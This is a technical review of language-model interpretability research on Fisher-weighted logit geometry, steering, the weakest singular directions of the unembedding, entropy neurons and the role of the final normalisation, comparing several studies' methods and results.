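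Every prediction can be located by either the state $u$ or the average row $\phi(u)$, and a straight line in one set of coordinates is generally curved in the other. Halfway between two states, the model gives more probability to tokens that fit both contexts. Park and colleagues found that between a context where "Paris" fits and one where "Berlin" fits, both names lost probability while words such as "the" and "called" gained it. Both cities remain likely at the midpoint of the two average rows, because the prediction there is roughly a mixture of the originals.

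The distinction matters for steering, in which an experimenter edits a state to make a concept more prominent. The usual recipe trains a linear probe, a vector $\beta$ for which $\beta\cdot u$ indicates how strongly the concept is present, and then adds a multiple of $\beta$ to $u$. Park and colleagues object that this mixes two kinds of vector. A probe acts on states through a dot product, as a token row does, so it belongs with the average rows. Their alternative, dual steering, looks for the state whose average row has moved along $\beta$:

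$$\phi(u')=\phi(u)+t\beta$$

Among all states with a given probe value, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original has this form. The divergence equals $A(u')-\phi(u)\cdot u'$ plus a constant, and its gradient in $u'$ is $\phi(u')-\phi(u)$. At the minimum, this gradient is perpendicular to every direction that leaves the probe value unchanged, so it is a multiple of $\beta$. If the prediction also factorises into the concept and everything else, the same state changes everything else as little as possible.

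In practice, the method takes many small steps, each solving $C_p\Delta=\epsilon\beta$ for the move $\Delta$, where $\epsilon$ is the step size. The method needs a correction whenever the prediction is concentrated on a few tokens. If only "father" and "uncle" are plausible, for example, the covariance of the rows contains almost no variation between male and female words, so the equation has no usable solution. Park and colleagues correct this by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to $C_p$, which pushes the state towards a less certain prediction until the missing variation appears.

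Park and colleagues compared dual steering with ordinary steering on Gemma-3-4B, using verb forms and English-to-French pairs, and on an image-text model, using objects and colours. Both methods made the target concept likely, but ordinary steering often shifted probability to unrelated tokens on the way, such as "to" when the aim was to turn "maintain" into "maintains". Dual steering generally preserved the rest of the prediction better. The gap was smaller when the probe was the difference between the average states with and without the concept, since ordinary steering also worked fairly well with that probe. Dual steering's guarantee requires the probe to predict the concept's probability correctly everywhere, and they found that it did not do so along the steered paths.

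Researchers usually steer earlier layers. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to those layers by replacing $C_p$ with $J^\top C_pJ$, where $J$ describes how a small change at the chosen layer alters the final state. To isolate the effect of the weighting, they ran the same procedure with the identity matrix instead. When both versions had the same effect on the target verb form, the unweighted one caused a median of 1.3 times as much KL divergence among unrelated tokens in GPT-2 Small. In the early and middle layers, the factor was 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B. About three quarters of the way through these two larger models, the difference was no longer significant.

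Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) extend the same construction back to the input in *Prompt Geometry*. They wrote 200 messages to a fictional bank's chatbot and made 50 one-token rewordings of each. In Qwen3-0.6B, a Fisher distance summed along the line between two prompts had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual change in prediction, against 0.21 for the Euclidean distance between the prompts' embeddings. The embedding distance is a weak baseline because it ignores everything the model does with the prompt. Two other distances, computed through the model without Fisher weights, also beat it by a wide margin. None of the distances tested was a logit distance.

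### What the weighting leaves out

The Fisher weights change with the prediction. In the three-token example, the second axis counts for twice as much as the first at the state (1, 0). At the state (0, 0), where all three tokens are equally likely, the first counts for 2,700 times as much as the second. So no single set of lengths and angles applies to every state. Cavanagh and colleagues note that the Fisher score between two prompts can depend on which prompt it is computed at, and that even their symmetric versions can violate the triangle inequality.

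Distances between predictions do not have to inherit this problem. The Fisher–Rao distance is the length of the shortest path between two distributions when the Fisher weights are updated along the way:

$$d_{\mathrm{FR}}(p,p')=2\arccos\sum_t\sqrt{p_tp'_t}$$

This distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. For logits (2, 1, 0), swapping the two most probable tokens gives a distance of 0.92, and swapping the two least probable gives 0.55. Picozzi used it to test whether ten models rank the same pairs of texts from nearest to farthest in the same way. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88, compared with 0.62 for distances between middle-layer states and 0.61 for last-layer states. However, all ten models learned to predict text, so one would expect their predictions to agree more than their states. The comparison also does not test Fisher weights against equal weights.

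The Fisher–Rao distance cannot provide a fixed linear geometry on states, which is much of the logit distance's appeal. Averaging $C_p$ over many documents, as Xu's ranking for compression does, restores such a geometry but ignores which tokens are plausible in a particular case.

A deeper objection is that any probability-weighted measure nearly ignores improbable tokens, even when they carry useful information. Hinton and colleagues give the example of two handwritten 2s. A network might rate one a thousand times likelier to be a 3 than a 7, and the other the reverse, with none of these probabilities above one in a million. The difference shows which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, but it hardly affects a probability-weighted loss. Nielsen and colleagues similarly explain that a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee similar representations, because large changes in the states can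 show up only in events with almost no probability.

Nazir and Morris (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, reconstructed hidden prompts from next-token probabilities over several steps of generation. Because a model's output vectors lie in a low-dimensional subspace, they could compress the full distribution without loss and use all of it, including the probabilities of unlikely tokens. This raised the rate of exact recovery to between 2 and 3.5 times that of earlier methods, in one case from 17 to 60 per cent. There is therefore good reason to count improbable tokens when testing whether two states encode the same text, but much less reason when testing whether the model will behave the same way.

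The Fisher term also has a weakness with improbable tokens that the KL divergence does not have. Suppose a token has a probability of one in a million and an edit raises its logit by 15. The token's new probability is 77 per cent and the KL divergence is 1.45 nats, but the Fisher term is only 0.0001 because it uses the original probability. The squared logit distance is about 225, which would reveal the change. For large edits, it is safer to compute the KL divergence directly.

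Xu's warnings also go beyond what the experiments tested. Xu warns that measures such as linear CKA, which compares two sets of states by whether they place the same inputs close together, could rate states as similar even though they lead to different predicted tokens. Xu also warns that editing methods that try to protect the prediction by keeping changes to the state small could protect it least along the weakest directions. Both warnings are plausible given the results at the last layer, but Xu acknowledges not testing either kind of method. The replaced states may also be combinations that never occur in normal use, although the donor swaps took their components from real texts.

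## How small the smallest singular values are, and what removing those directions does

Xu's results are hard to reconcile with the name "effective null space". Xu removed the unembedding's weakest directions at the last layer while holding the scale of the final normalisation fixed, and the prediction still changed. If those directions contributed nothing directly to the logits, removing them could have affected the prediction only through that scale. Other researchers have removed much the same directions and reported almost no effect. Published descriptions of how weak the directions are also differ.

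### How the spectrum ends

GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, is the clearest example of a model with an unembedding null space. Stolfo and colleagues found that the sorted singular values of its unembedding drop sharply to nearly zero at about the 755th, which fits their cutoff of 12 directions. One of the 12 probably has a singular value of zero because of their preprocessing. LayerNorm removes the mean of the state's coordinates, so the preprocessing subtracts each row's mean from that row in the matrix after LayerNorm. This makes the all-ones direction an exact null direction.

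Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, found the same drop while trying to infer a model's width from its outputs alone. They collected logit vectors for more random prompts than the model has dimensions and computed the singular values of the resulting matrix. The number of values before the largest relative drop should equal the width. For GPT-2 Small they counted 757 instead of 768. At higher numerical precision all 768 dimensions appeared, but the smallest dozen or so values were still far below the rest. In GPT-2 XL, two Pythia models and two LLaMA models, the count was either exact or off by one. The method measures the unembedding and the states together, so it cannot show which one causes a gap, but the results suggest that GPT-2 Small is unusual.

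None of Xu's ten models is from the GPT-2 family. In all ten, the singular values decline smoothly into the lowest five per cent, and the largest value inside that band is within 0.3 per cent of the smallest value outside it. The mean squared singular value in the band is 0.31 to 0.41 times the mean over all directions, so the unembedding stretches a typical direction in the band 56 to 64 per cent as much as a typical direction overall. Only the two Qwen3 models have any singular values near zero, and they have only a few.

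Three other papers describe the end of the spectrum in stronger terms than Xu does. Cancedda found one large singular value in LLaMA 2, followed by a tail that declines only at the very end. *HARP* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on detecting false answers, calls the last five per cent of singular values "markedly smaller" than the rest, but notes that exact zeros are rare. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) reports a sharp drop in the last five per cent.

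| Source | Models | Matrix | Cutoff | End of the spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolfo and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | $\gamma$ folded in, centred | 12 of 768 (1.6%) | Sharp drop to nearly zero |
| Stolfo and colleagues | LLaMA2 7B and five others | $\gamma$ folded in, centred | Lowest 1% | No drop reported |
| Cancedda | LLaMA 2 7B, 13B and 70B | $\gamma$ folded in, uncentred | Lowest 5% | Decline at the very end |
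| Hu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B | Raw | Lowest 5% | Markedly smaller values, rarely zero |
| Joshi and colleagues | Phi-2, Llama-3-8B | Raw | Lowest 5, 10 and 15% | Sharp drop |
| Xu | Seven Pythia models, Llama-3.1-8B, two Qwen3 models | $\gamma$ folded in, centred | Lowest 5% | Smooth decline, near-zero values only in Qwen3 |

These descriptions conflict less than they seem to. Stolfo and colleagues decomposed the same kind of matrix as Xu, but they report the sharp drop in a model that Xu did not test. For LLaMA2 7B and the five other models, they took the lowest one per cent of singular values by convention, without identifying a break. Hu and colleagues and Xu both examined Llama-3.1-8B, but their descriptions can both be true, because a curve can bend steeply downwards at its end without having a gap.

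The choice of cutoff matters more in models with a clear drop in the singular values. In GPT-2 Small, a five per cent band would hold 38 directions, of which only about 12 are nearly null, so an experiment on the whole band would measure mainly the other 26. In Pythia or Llama there is no such drop at one or five per cent, so any result for "the null space" applies to an arbitrary slice of a continuous spectrum.

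It is unclear why GPT-2 Small differs. Stolfo and colleagues suspect dropout, which randomly sets some coordinates to zero during training. This encourages a model to store information redundantly, which could make the columns of the unembedding nearly dependent. They compared two versions of Pythia-160M that were identical except that one was trained with dropout on the residual stream. The version with dropout had lower singular values overall, and the gap was widest for the smallest ten or so. But Carlini and colleagues found no comparable drop in GPT-2 XL, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation unless OpenAI used it differently in training the two GPT-2 models.

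### Which matrix to decompose

The raw unembedding acts on the state after $\gamma$ has rescaled its coordinates. Folding $\gamma$ into the unembedding gives a matrix that acts on the standardised state $u$ and can have very different singular values. Suppose a raw unembedding has two perpendicular columns of length 10, and $\gamma$ is (1, 0.01). The raw singular values are 10 and 10, and the folded ones are 10 and 0.1. A unit change in the second coordinate of $u$ moves the logits by 0.1 whichever matrix is used. With the raw matrix, this is a change of length 0.01 multiplied by a singular value of 10, and with the folded matrix, it is a change of length 1 multiplied by a singular value of 0.1. Only the folded singular values show that the logits depend very little on that coordinate of $u$.

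This is the source of the near-zero directions in Qwen3. In Qwen3-8B, they are two of the 205 directions in the bottom band but account for 43 per cent of the squared length of the change that Xu made in the band. In Qwen3-1.7B, they are three of 102 and account for 38 per cent. With the normalisation scale fixed, that part of the change has almost no effect, but it still counts towards the length that Xu's random changes had to match, so the comparison understated the bottom band's effect. When Xu left the near-zero directions out, the band's KL divergence rose from 3.5 to 7.7 times the random value in Qwen3-8B, and from 4.1 to 8.5 times in Qwen3-1.7B.

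So Qwen3 has something close to a true null space, and removing it does not harm the direct path from state to logits. But it makes up only a tiny part of the directions that a five per cent cutoff selects.

Vocabulary centring changes the spectrum much less than folding in $\gamma$ can. If $W$ is the uncentred matrix, $W_c$ the centred one and $\bar w$ the mean row, then

$$W^\top W=W_c^\top W_c+V\,\bar w\,\bar w^\top$$

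The last term has rank one, and a standard result on such additions gives

$$\sigma_{i+1}(W)\ \le\ \sigma_i(W_c)\ \le\ \sigma_i(W)$$

Centring can lower a singular value, but never below the next one in the uncentred list. When thousands of values are closely spaced, it can therefore barely change the spectrum. The exception is the smallest value, which has no next one to limit it and can fall to zero, so centring can add at most one null direction.

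Leaving the matrix uncentred can affect the largest singular values more than the smallest. The uncentred matrix stretches a unit vector along the mean row by at least $\sqrt V$ times the length of that row, which is about 179 times for LLaMA 2's vocabulary of 32,000. A direction can therefore seem to affect the output strongly because all tokens share a large component along it, even though the softmax cancels that component. This may partly explain the one large singular value in Cancedda's spectrum. However, Cancedda found that the corresponding direction tracks token frequency, so it does not affect all tokens equally.

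Xu repeated the equal-length comparison in both alternative bases. With $\gamma$ folded in but no centring, in all ten models the band still moved the logits less than random changes did and moved the prediction more. The squared logit distance was 0.10 to 0.29 times its random value, and the KL divergence was 3.9 to 11.2 times its random value. In the raw basis the same held for nine models. The exception was Pythia-70M, where the KL divergence was 0.71 times the random value and the loss did not rise more than under random changes.

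Pythia-70M is the smallest of the ten models, with 512 dimensions. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, tracked the singular values of Pythia unembeddings through training. In models with fewer than 410 million parameters, the values became increasingly equal until a single value abruptly came to dominate. Performance fell at about the same time. In larger models the spectrum stayed fairly stable. This collapse could make the bottom band of Pythia-70M less meaningful, but Pythia-160M went through the same collapse and passes Xu's test in the raw basis, so the Pythia-70M exception remains unexplained.

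### Removing the weakest directions at the last layer

Removing a direction with a small singular value can still change the logits noticeably if the state has a large component along it, as final states often do. In Xu's models, the bottom band held on average 1.5 to 6.6 times its share of the variance even in the residual stream just before and after the second-to-last layer.

Four papers report what happens when one removes these directions at the output.

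| Source | Models | Text | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancedda | LLaMA 2 7B, 13B and 70B | Web text | Random directions, same number | Loss rises more than under the control |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B | Questions, some with a passage | None | Generated tokens keep their top ranks |
| Joshi and colleagues | Phi-2 | Multiple-choice questions | None | Accuracy largely unchanged |
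| Xu | Ten models | Web text and code | Random directions, same number or same length of change | KL divergence and loss rise more than under the control |

Cancedda's result comes from filtering the residual stream at every layer, including the last. As Xu points out, removing the darkest five per cent of directions after the final layers raised the loss more than removing the same number of random directions. Attention sinks cannot explain this, since no attention follows the last layer. But Cancedda filtered the state before the final normalisation, which then rescaled what was left, so part of the rise in loss may come from the changed scale.

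Hu and colleagues' theory requires that removing these directions be harmless. They divide the final hidden state into a "semantic" part, which determines the next token, and a "reasoning" part, which the unembedding filters out. The reasoning part lies in the span of the lowest five per cent of singular directions. When they computed the logits without it, the tokens that the model would have generated kept their top rankings. They also argued that the removal loses little of the matrix. By Xu's figures for the folded and centred matrix, the bottom band holds 1.6 to 2.1 per cent of the sum of squared singular values, so dropping it changes the matrix by 12 to 14 per cent in Frobenius norm. This small change could still affect the prediction if plausible tokens differ mainly in the removed directions.

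The detector built on this division is a small neural network that receives each token's component in the reasoning subspace and estimates whether the answer is false. On trivia questions, its AUROC was about 0.93 for both models. On another question set, replacing the weakest singular directions with randomly chosen ones lowered the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.68 for Qwen and from 0.89 to 0.60 for Llama. The weakest directions clearly carry useful information about the answer, but these results don't establish Hu and colleagues' view that the information is hidden from the output. If these directions help to separate the leading candidates, as Xu found, the detector might be picking up traces of how the model chose between two answers.

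Joshi and colleagues removed the smallest 5, 10 and 15 per cent of Phi-2's singular values and tested it on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions. Accuracy hardly changed, but calibration, meaning how well the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, fluctuated. The measure of the worst mismatch at any confidence level fluctuated most. In the middle layers, whose states the researchers read with the logit lens, calibration sometimes improved and sometimes worsened. They concluded that the weakest directions play a supporting role in calibration.

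### Measures, controls and prompts

Removing directions can change the loss without changing accuracy. Suppose a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and removing some directions changes these to 0.9 and 0.1. The top token stays the same, so a ranking test shows no change. The KL divergence is 0.31 nats, and if the second token was the right one, the loss rises by 1.39 nats. In Joshi and colleagues' results, answers are similarly stable while confidence shifts. Average accuracy can also stay the same when changes on individual examples cancel out. Xu cites Dutta and colleagues, who found in 2024 that compressed models with the same overall accuracy as the original can differ from it on individual examples.

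The measure cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Xu also found many changes in the top token. To match Hu and colleagues' test more closely, Xu repeated the removal on Llama-3.1-8B, in the raw basis and with the component set to zero, but on web documents. The original top token stayed first in 47 per cent of documents, compared with 68 per cent after random removals of equal length, and the KL divergence was 4.3 times its value after the random removals. The model and the choice of matrix therefore don't explain the difference from Hu and colleagues' result, which leaves the prompts and the scoring method as possible explanations.

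The two Qwen3 models show how much the scoring matters. After the removal, the original top token stayed first in only 15 to 16 per cent of documents. Random removals did even worse by this count, at 5 to 13 per cent, so the weakest directions appear the safer ones to remove. The median rank of the original top token suggests the opposite:

| Model | Weakest directions removed | Random removal of equal length |
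|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3,434 | 57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37,732 | 1,110 |

The KL divergence was also higher for the weakest directions, at 2.0 times the random value in the smaller model and 1.3 times in the larger one. Reporting only how often the top token stayed the same would have led to the wrong conclusion about the prediction as a whole.

These removals were drastic because they took away much of the state. In the raw basis, the lowest five per cent of directions held 24 per cent of the squared length of the normalised state in Llama-3.1-8B, 47 per cent in Qwen3-1.7B and 69 per cent in Qwen3-8B. Setting the component to zero also deletes the part that is the same for every text, which the model may use as a constant adjustment to its logits. Xu's main experiment kept that part by substituting the average component, and changed the top token in at most 48 per cent of documents. Part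 of the difference between the two experiments' results comes from the basis, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of zeroing.

The large components also make the choice of control important. A random five per cent of directions would hold about five per cent of the squared length of an average state, so matching the lengths makes the random removal about five times as large in Llama and 14 times as large in Qwen3-8B. Matching lengths is the right control for testing whether a given amount of change does more damage along weak directions. For compressing the matrix, the natural control is to remove the same number of random directions without rescaling. In Xu's data, removing the weakest directions does more damage than either control. Hu and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues used neither control in their removal tests, so we can't tell whether their models tolerated the loss of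 the weakest directions in particular or would have tolerated the loss of any five per cent.

The prompts may also matter. Hu and colleagues used short questions whose answers are often names, and the later tokens of a name follow almost automatically from the first. Xu's data give little support for expecting such confident predictions to survive the removal. In the Pythia models, removing the bottom band added 0.23 to 2.02 nats of loss in the third of documents where the model was most certain, and 0.01 to 0.33 nats in the third where it was least certain.

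The contrast share is a better candidate. It is the part of the difference between the two leading tokens that lies in the bottom band, and it varies a lot with the text. In the Llama and Qwen models it was 4 to 7 per cent at the eighth token of code, far below its level on web text. In Qwen3-8B, the one model where Xu's comparison failed at that token, it was 5 per cent. If the plausible answers to trivia questions, or the letters A to D, differ mostly along stronger directions, removing the weakest ones would barely reorder them. Nobody has reported this share for either kind of prompt.

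### What retraining would change

All four removal experiments left the rest of the model unchanged. A model that could adapt might lose much less. Godey and colleagues froze several language models and trained new unembeddings of limited rank on their final states, using about 150 million tokens. Performance suffered noticeably only when the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. For Pythia-1B, the loss began to rise at a rank where even the best approximation of the original matrix would have a relative error of 0.6, whereas Xu's removals without retraining caused clear damage at 0.12 to 0.14.

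The new unembeddings could read any directions of the state, including those that the old ones read weakly. The experiment therefore shows that a model can often work with fewer directions if those directions are not fixed in advance, but not that the information in the weakest directions is dispensable. Deleting the directions with the smallest singular values can remove distinctions that the trained model relies on.

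### An experiment that would decide between the explanations

The missing test is to run Llama-3.1-8B on both Hu and colleagues' questions and web text, with the same removal and random controls, and record the top token's rank, the KL divergence and the loss. If the KL divergence on the questions is well above the control while the top token stays first, the choice of measure explains most of the disagreement. If the KL divergence is no higher than the control on the questions but is higher on web text, the difference in prompts explains most of it. Repeating the test with the removed component set to its average instead of zero would separate the damage from losing text-specific information from the damage from losing the constant part.

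For Phi-2, we can get part of the answer without new model runs, because the share of the difference between two answer letters that lies in the weakest directions depends only on $\gamma$ and the unembedding. If that share is well below five per cent for all six pairs of letters, Xu's account would predict stable MMLU accuracy, and we could infer little from that stability about how removing the same directions would affect ordinary text.

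## What the final normalisation hides and what it lets through

Xu kept the scale of the final normalisation fixed when removing directions that the unembedding reads only weakly, whereas Cancedda let the model recompute the scale. This matters because a component that the unembedding does not read can change the prediction only through that scale.

### Two ways to lengthen a state

Doubling the final hidden state does not change the logits, but doubling the hidden state at an earlier layer can. The next layer receives a normalised copy of the state, so it adds an output of the usual size to a residual stream that is twice as large, which halves the output's size relative to the stream.

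Adding a component in the unembedding's null space to the final state changes the logits, because the final normalisation then scales down the rest of the state. In Wendler's example, a perpendicular component of length 4 raised the state's length from 3 to 5, which multiplied every logit by three fifths. Logits of (4, 2, 0) would become (2.4, 1.2, 0), and the top token's probability would fall from 0.87 to 0.72. The cosine between the two logit vectors is 1, but after vocabulary centring they are 1.13 apart, and the KL divergence is 0.07 nats.

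In general, if the readable part has length $a$ and the unread part goes from length $b$ to $b'$, every logit is multiplied by

$$\sqrt{\frac{a^2+b^2}{a^2+b'^2}}$$

Changing the length of the part of the final state that the unembedding does not read is equivalent to changing the temperature, because the final normalisation rescales the rest of the state. A longer unread part flattens the prediction and a shorter one sharpens it. Real states usually have an unread or weakly read part already, so a layer can also raise the model's confidence by cancelling some of it. Only the length of that part matters, so reversing its sign changes nothing. In models with LayerNorm, the contribution of $\beta$ to the logits stays fixed while the rest is rescaled, so the equivalence is not quite exact.

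### Entropy neurons

Some models have neurons that work mainly through this change of scale. A neuron is one unit in the inner layer of an MLP, and it adds a fixed output vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. In 2023, Katz and Belinkov noticed neurons in GPT-2 that had large weights but hardly any effect on the logits, and guessed that they acted as regularisers. Gurnee and colleagues found them independently and named them entropy neurons, because raising their activation changed the entropy of the prediction more than raising the activation of other neurons did. Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is, so a confident prediction has low entropy.

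Stolfo and colleagues worked out the mechanism. They searched the last layer of GPT-2 Small for neurons with long output vectors whose cosine with the token rows varied little between tokens. Such a neuron moves all logits by about the same amount, which has almost no effect on the softmax. Because training penalises large weights, the vectors' length suggested that these neurons affected the prediction in some other way. Their output vectors lay almost entirely in the effective null space.

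For the causal test, they replaced a neuron's activation with its average over a reference text and measured the absolute change in loss twice. Recomputing the normalisation scale gave the neuron's total effect. Keeping the original scale gave its direct effect. The share that passes through the scale is then

$$1-\frac{\text{direct effect}}{\text{total effect}}$$

On 25,600 tokens of web text, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger, and for some the direct effect was a small fraction of it. The share of the total effect that passed through the scale was around 80 per cent in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but 30 to 40 per cent in Gemma 2B and two Pythia models. These shares do not divide the effect exactly, because the two routes can change the loss in opposite directions.

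Pythia's lower share is consistent with its unembedding having no clear null space, since a neuron that writes along the unembedding's weakest directions still changes the logits a little. But LLaMA2 7B has no reported gap in its spectrum either, so this cannot be the whole reason. Stolfo and colleagues suspect differences in architecture and training.

The neurons appear to limit the loss from confident mistakes. In the example above, flattening the prediction raises the loss from 0.14 to 0.33 nats if the top token is right, but lowers it from 4.14 to 2.73 nats if the least likely token is right. The strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B both show this pattern, slightly raising the loss on correct predictions and limiting it on confident errors.

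Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens twice in a row, and the model became much more certain during the repetition. When they stopped the strongest entropy neuron from rising above its average activation in the first half, entropy dropped by up to 70 per cent. Doing the same to two other entropy neurons slightly raised entropy, so those two had been making the model more confident. That would make sense if they wrote in the opposite direction to a component already in the residual stream that the unembedding doesn't read.

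### What attribution with a frozen scale leaves out

Researchers often use direct logit attribution to find out which part of a model produced a prediction. The method multiplies a component's output by the unembedding and divides by the normalisation scale from the original run. It is attractive because, with the scale frozen, the contributions of all components add up exactly to the logits. But an entropy neuron's contribution comes out close to zero, or nearly equal for all tokens.

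The missing part has a simple form. Let $r$ be the final hidden state, $c$ the component, $s$ the original scale, and $s'$ the scale after removing $c$. Leaving aside LayerNorm's mean subtraction, the true direct effect of $c$ on the logits is

$$\frac{Wr}{s}-\frac{W(r-c)}{s'}=\frac{Wc}{s}+\Bigl(\frac1s-\frac1{s'}\Bigr)W(r-c)$$

The first term on the right is the attribution. The second is a multiple of the logits produced by the rest of the state, so it changes the temperature. For the unread component of length 4, the attribution is zero and the second term is (−1.6, −0.8, 0), which is the whole change from (4, 2, 0) to (2.4, 1.2, 0).

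The omission also matters for ordinary components. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared the attribution with the true direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 Small. The average error on the correct token's logit was 49 per cent of the average effect. Their formulas use raw logits, so some of this error may be an equal shift in every token's logit, which would not affect the prediction.

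### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Baroni and colleagues also tested GPT-2 with scales that do not depend on the state. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a constant, one LayerNorm at a time, ending with the final normalisation, and fine-tuned the model between replacements. In all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the loss afterwards on a filtered text collection was only 0.03 to 0.10 nats above that of the best comparison model.

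The 2025 paper concludes that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The 2026 conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that these models can do without it at inference, which is closer to the evidence. Longer fine-tuning did not close the remaining gap in loss.

If the normalisation scale is constant, a component in the unembedding null space cannot affect the logits. When GPT-2 Medium was fine-tuned with a constant scale in place of LayerNorm, it kept the same three strongest entropy neurons, with their long output vectors. Replacing their activations with averages, however, no longer changed the loss. In the original model, replacing all three neurons' activations in this way lowered entropy by over 3 per cent and changed the loss by only 0.1 per cent. A constant scale already rules out any effect through normalisation,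 so the experiment shows that almost no direct effect remains. Fine-tuning contributed to this result, because the neurons also weakened in a control model fine-tuned with LayerNorm in place.

Models without LayerNorm tended to be overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 0.02 to 0.034. Disabling the top three entropy neurons in the GPT-2 Small control lowered its entropy to that of the model without LayerNorm, but a difference of about 0.06 in loss remained, so losing these neurons does not explain the whole difference between the two models.

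GPT-2 XL, the largest model, fits this account less well. Its entropy fell only from 2.396 to 2.381 without LayerNorm, and fine-tuning with LayerNorm in place lowered it more, to 2.358. A blog post by the same team, also titled *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, reports that the top three entropy neurons have about a tenth of the effect in XL that they have in GPT-2 Small, and that they raise confidence instead of lowering it. The paper's appendix describes the direction of the effect differently, but XL is an exception only under the blog's description. The team suggests that XL's less distinct null space may explain the weaker effect.

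The final normalisation also limits how confident a model can be. The standardised state $u$ has length at most $\sqrt d$, so apart from the constant due to $\beta$, no token's logit can exceed $\sqrt d$ times the length of its row. GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm has no such limit. On an unfiltered text collection, its average loss was 130, against 2.4 for the original, although the median loss barely changed. Three sequences out of 10,000 caused nearly all of the increase. They contained characters or combinations absent from the fine-tuning text, and the loss on single tokens reached the millions.

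In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's state normally grows to several times the length of the others, but with LayerNorm removed it stays about as long as they are. The removal reduced the share of heads that give the first token at least 30 per cent of their attention only from 55 to 45 per cent, so most attention sinks in this model do not depend on an unusually long state.

The architecture therefore determines whether the length of the final state matters. *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026) describes a way to turn normalisers into fixed linear or affine maps during training, so that neighbouring matrices can absorb them. If a designer did this to the final normalisation, doubling the final state would double its contribution to the logits and sharpen the prediction.

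### Weakly read directions with the scale recomputed

Stolfo and colleagues' account raises a doubt about Xu's result. If the weakest directions affect the prediction mainly through the scale, then fixing the scale excludes their main effect, and recomputing the scale might change the result.

Xu therefore repeated the comparison with the scale recomputed after each change. In all ten models, changes to the bottom band still altered the prediction and raised the loss more than random changes of equal length. Across 56 further combinations of models, texts and positions, the ratio of the band's KL divergence to that of the random changes was 1.00 to 1.21 times its value under the fixed scale, and the excess loss was at most 0.17 nats higher. The random changes also alter the state's length, so part of the scale's effect cancels in these comparisons. The small differences therefore do not prove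 that the scale itself has little influence.

In a second, more direct check, Xu subtracted the part of each logit change that was parallel to the original logits, which is the part a change of temperature would produce. In every model, the Fisher term of what remained was still larger for the bottom band than for random changes.

The two sets of results are compatible because the interventions differ. Stolfo and colleagues disabled single neurons chosen for having almost no direct effect on the logits, whereas Xu replaced the state's whole component along five per cent of its directions. A component that the unembedding reads only weakly can flatten a prediction through its length and also shift probability among the leading tokens through its direction.

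### Angle and length in late layers

If the final normalisation discards length, the angle between two states should track the difference between their predictions more closely than the distance between the states does. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, found this in the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They recorded the state at the fourth-to-last token, which varies between passages, in sets of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. For every pair of states, they compared the angle and the Euclidean distance with a symmetric version of the KL divergence between the two predictions.

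In roughly the last third of the layers, pairs at larger angles also differed more in their predictions. Euclidean distance had no stable relationship with the predictions at any depth. But when every state came from the final full stop of its passage, and so belonged to the same token, both angle and Euclidean distance tracked the predictions increasingly well with depth. States of different tokens apparently vary in length for reasons unrelated to the prediction, and this variation dominates the Euclidean distance.

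They then intervened on a calendar task with 144 prompts, such as asking which month comes four months after May. At the last token, they kept the state's length but gave it the average direction of states that lead to another answer. In the late layers, this shifted the model's output towards that answer. Changing only the length, to the average for the other answer, did not do this at any layer.

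Haim and McNamee suggest as a possible reason that the length of the final state acts as an inverse temperature, which sharpens the prediction without changing the ranking of the tokens. Their formula applies the unembedding directly to the final state, but all three models first apply RMSNorm, which cancels that length. Instead, the share of the state's length that lies along directions the unembedding reads acts as an inverse temperature.

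The algebra therefore guarantees that changing the length after the last layer will fail. The failure at earlier layers is a real finding, because rescaling there changes the relative weight of later layers' outputs. However, the experiment measured the model's preference for one month over another, so it provides little evidence about whether length affects confidence.

The angle between states is also an imperfect guide, because it depends on the unread part. If two states have the same readable part of length 3 and opposite unread parts of length 4, the angle between them is about 106 degrees, but their logits are identical.

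### Which measures register length and confidence

The table reports four measures for changes in the final hidden state. The readable part of the state has length 3 and, on its own, gives the logits (4, 2, 0). The unembedding scales all readable directions equally. Logit distance and cosine both use vocabulary-centred logits.

| Change to the final state | Raw-state distance | Logit distance | Logit cosine | KL divergence |
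|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the whole state | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Add an unread component of length 4 | 4 | 1.13 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Reverse that unread component | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Turn the readable part so that the top two logits swap | 3 | 2.83 | 0.5 | 1.50 |

Raw-state distance reflects any change in the state's length, even one that doesn't affect the prediction. Doubling the state leaves the prediction unchanged but gives the same distance as swapping the two leading tokens. The logit distance and the KL divergence are unaffected by length alone, but they reflect the loss of confidence in the second row. The cosine reflects neither the change in length nor the loss of confidence.

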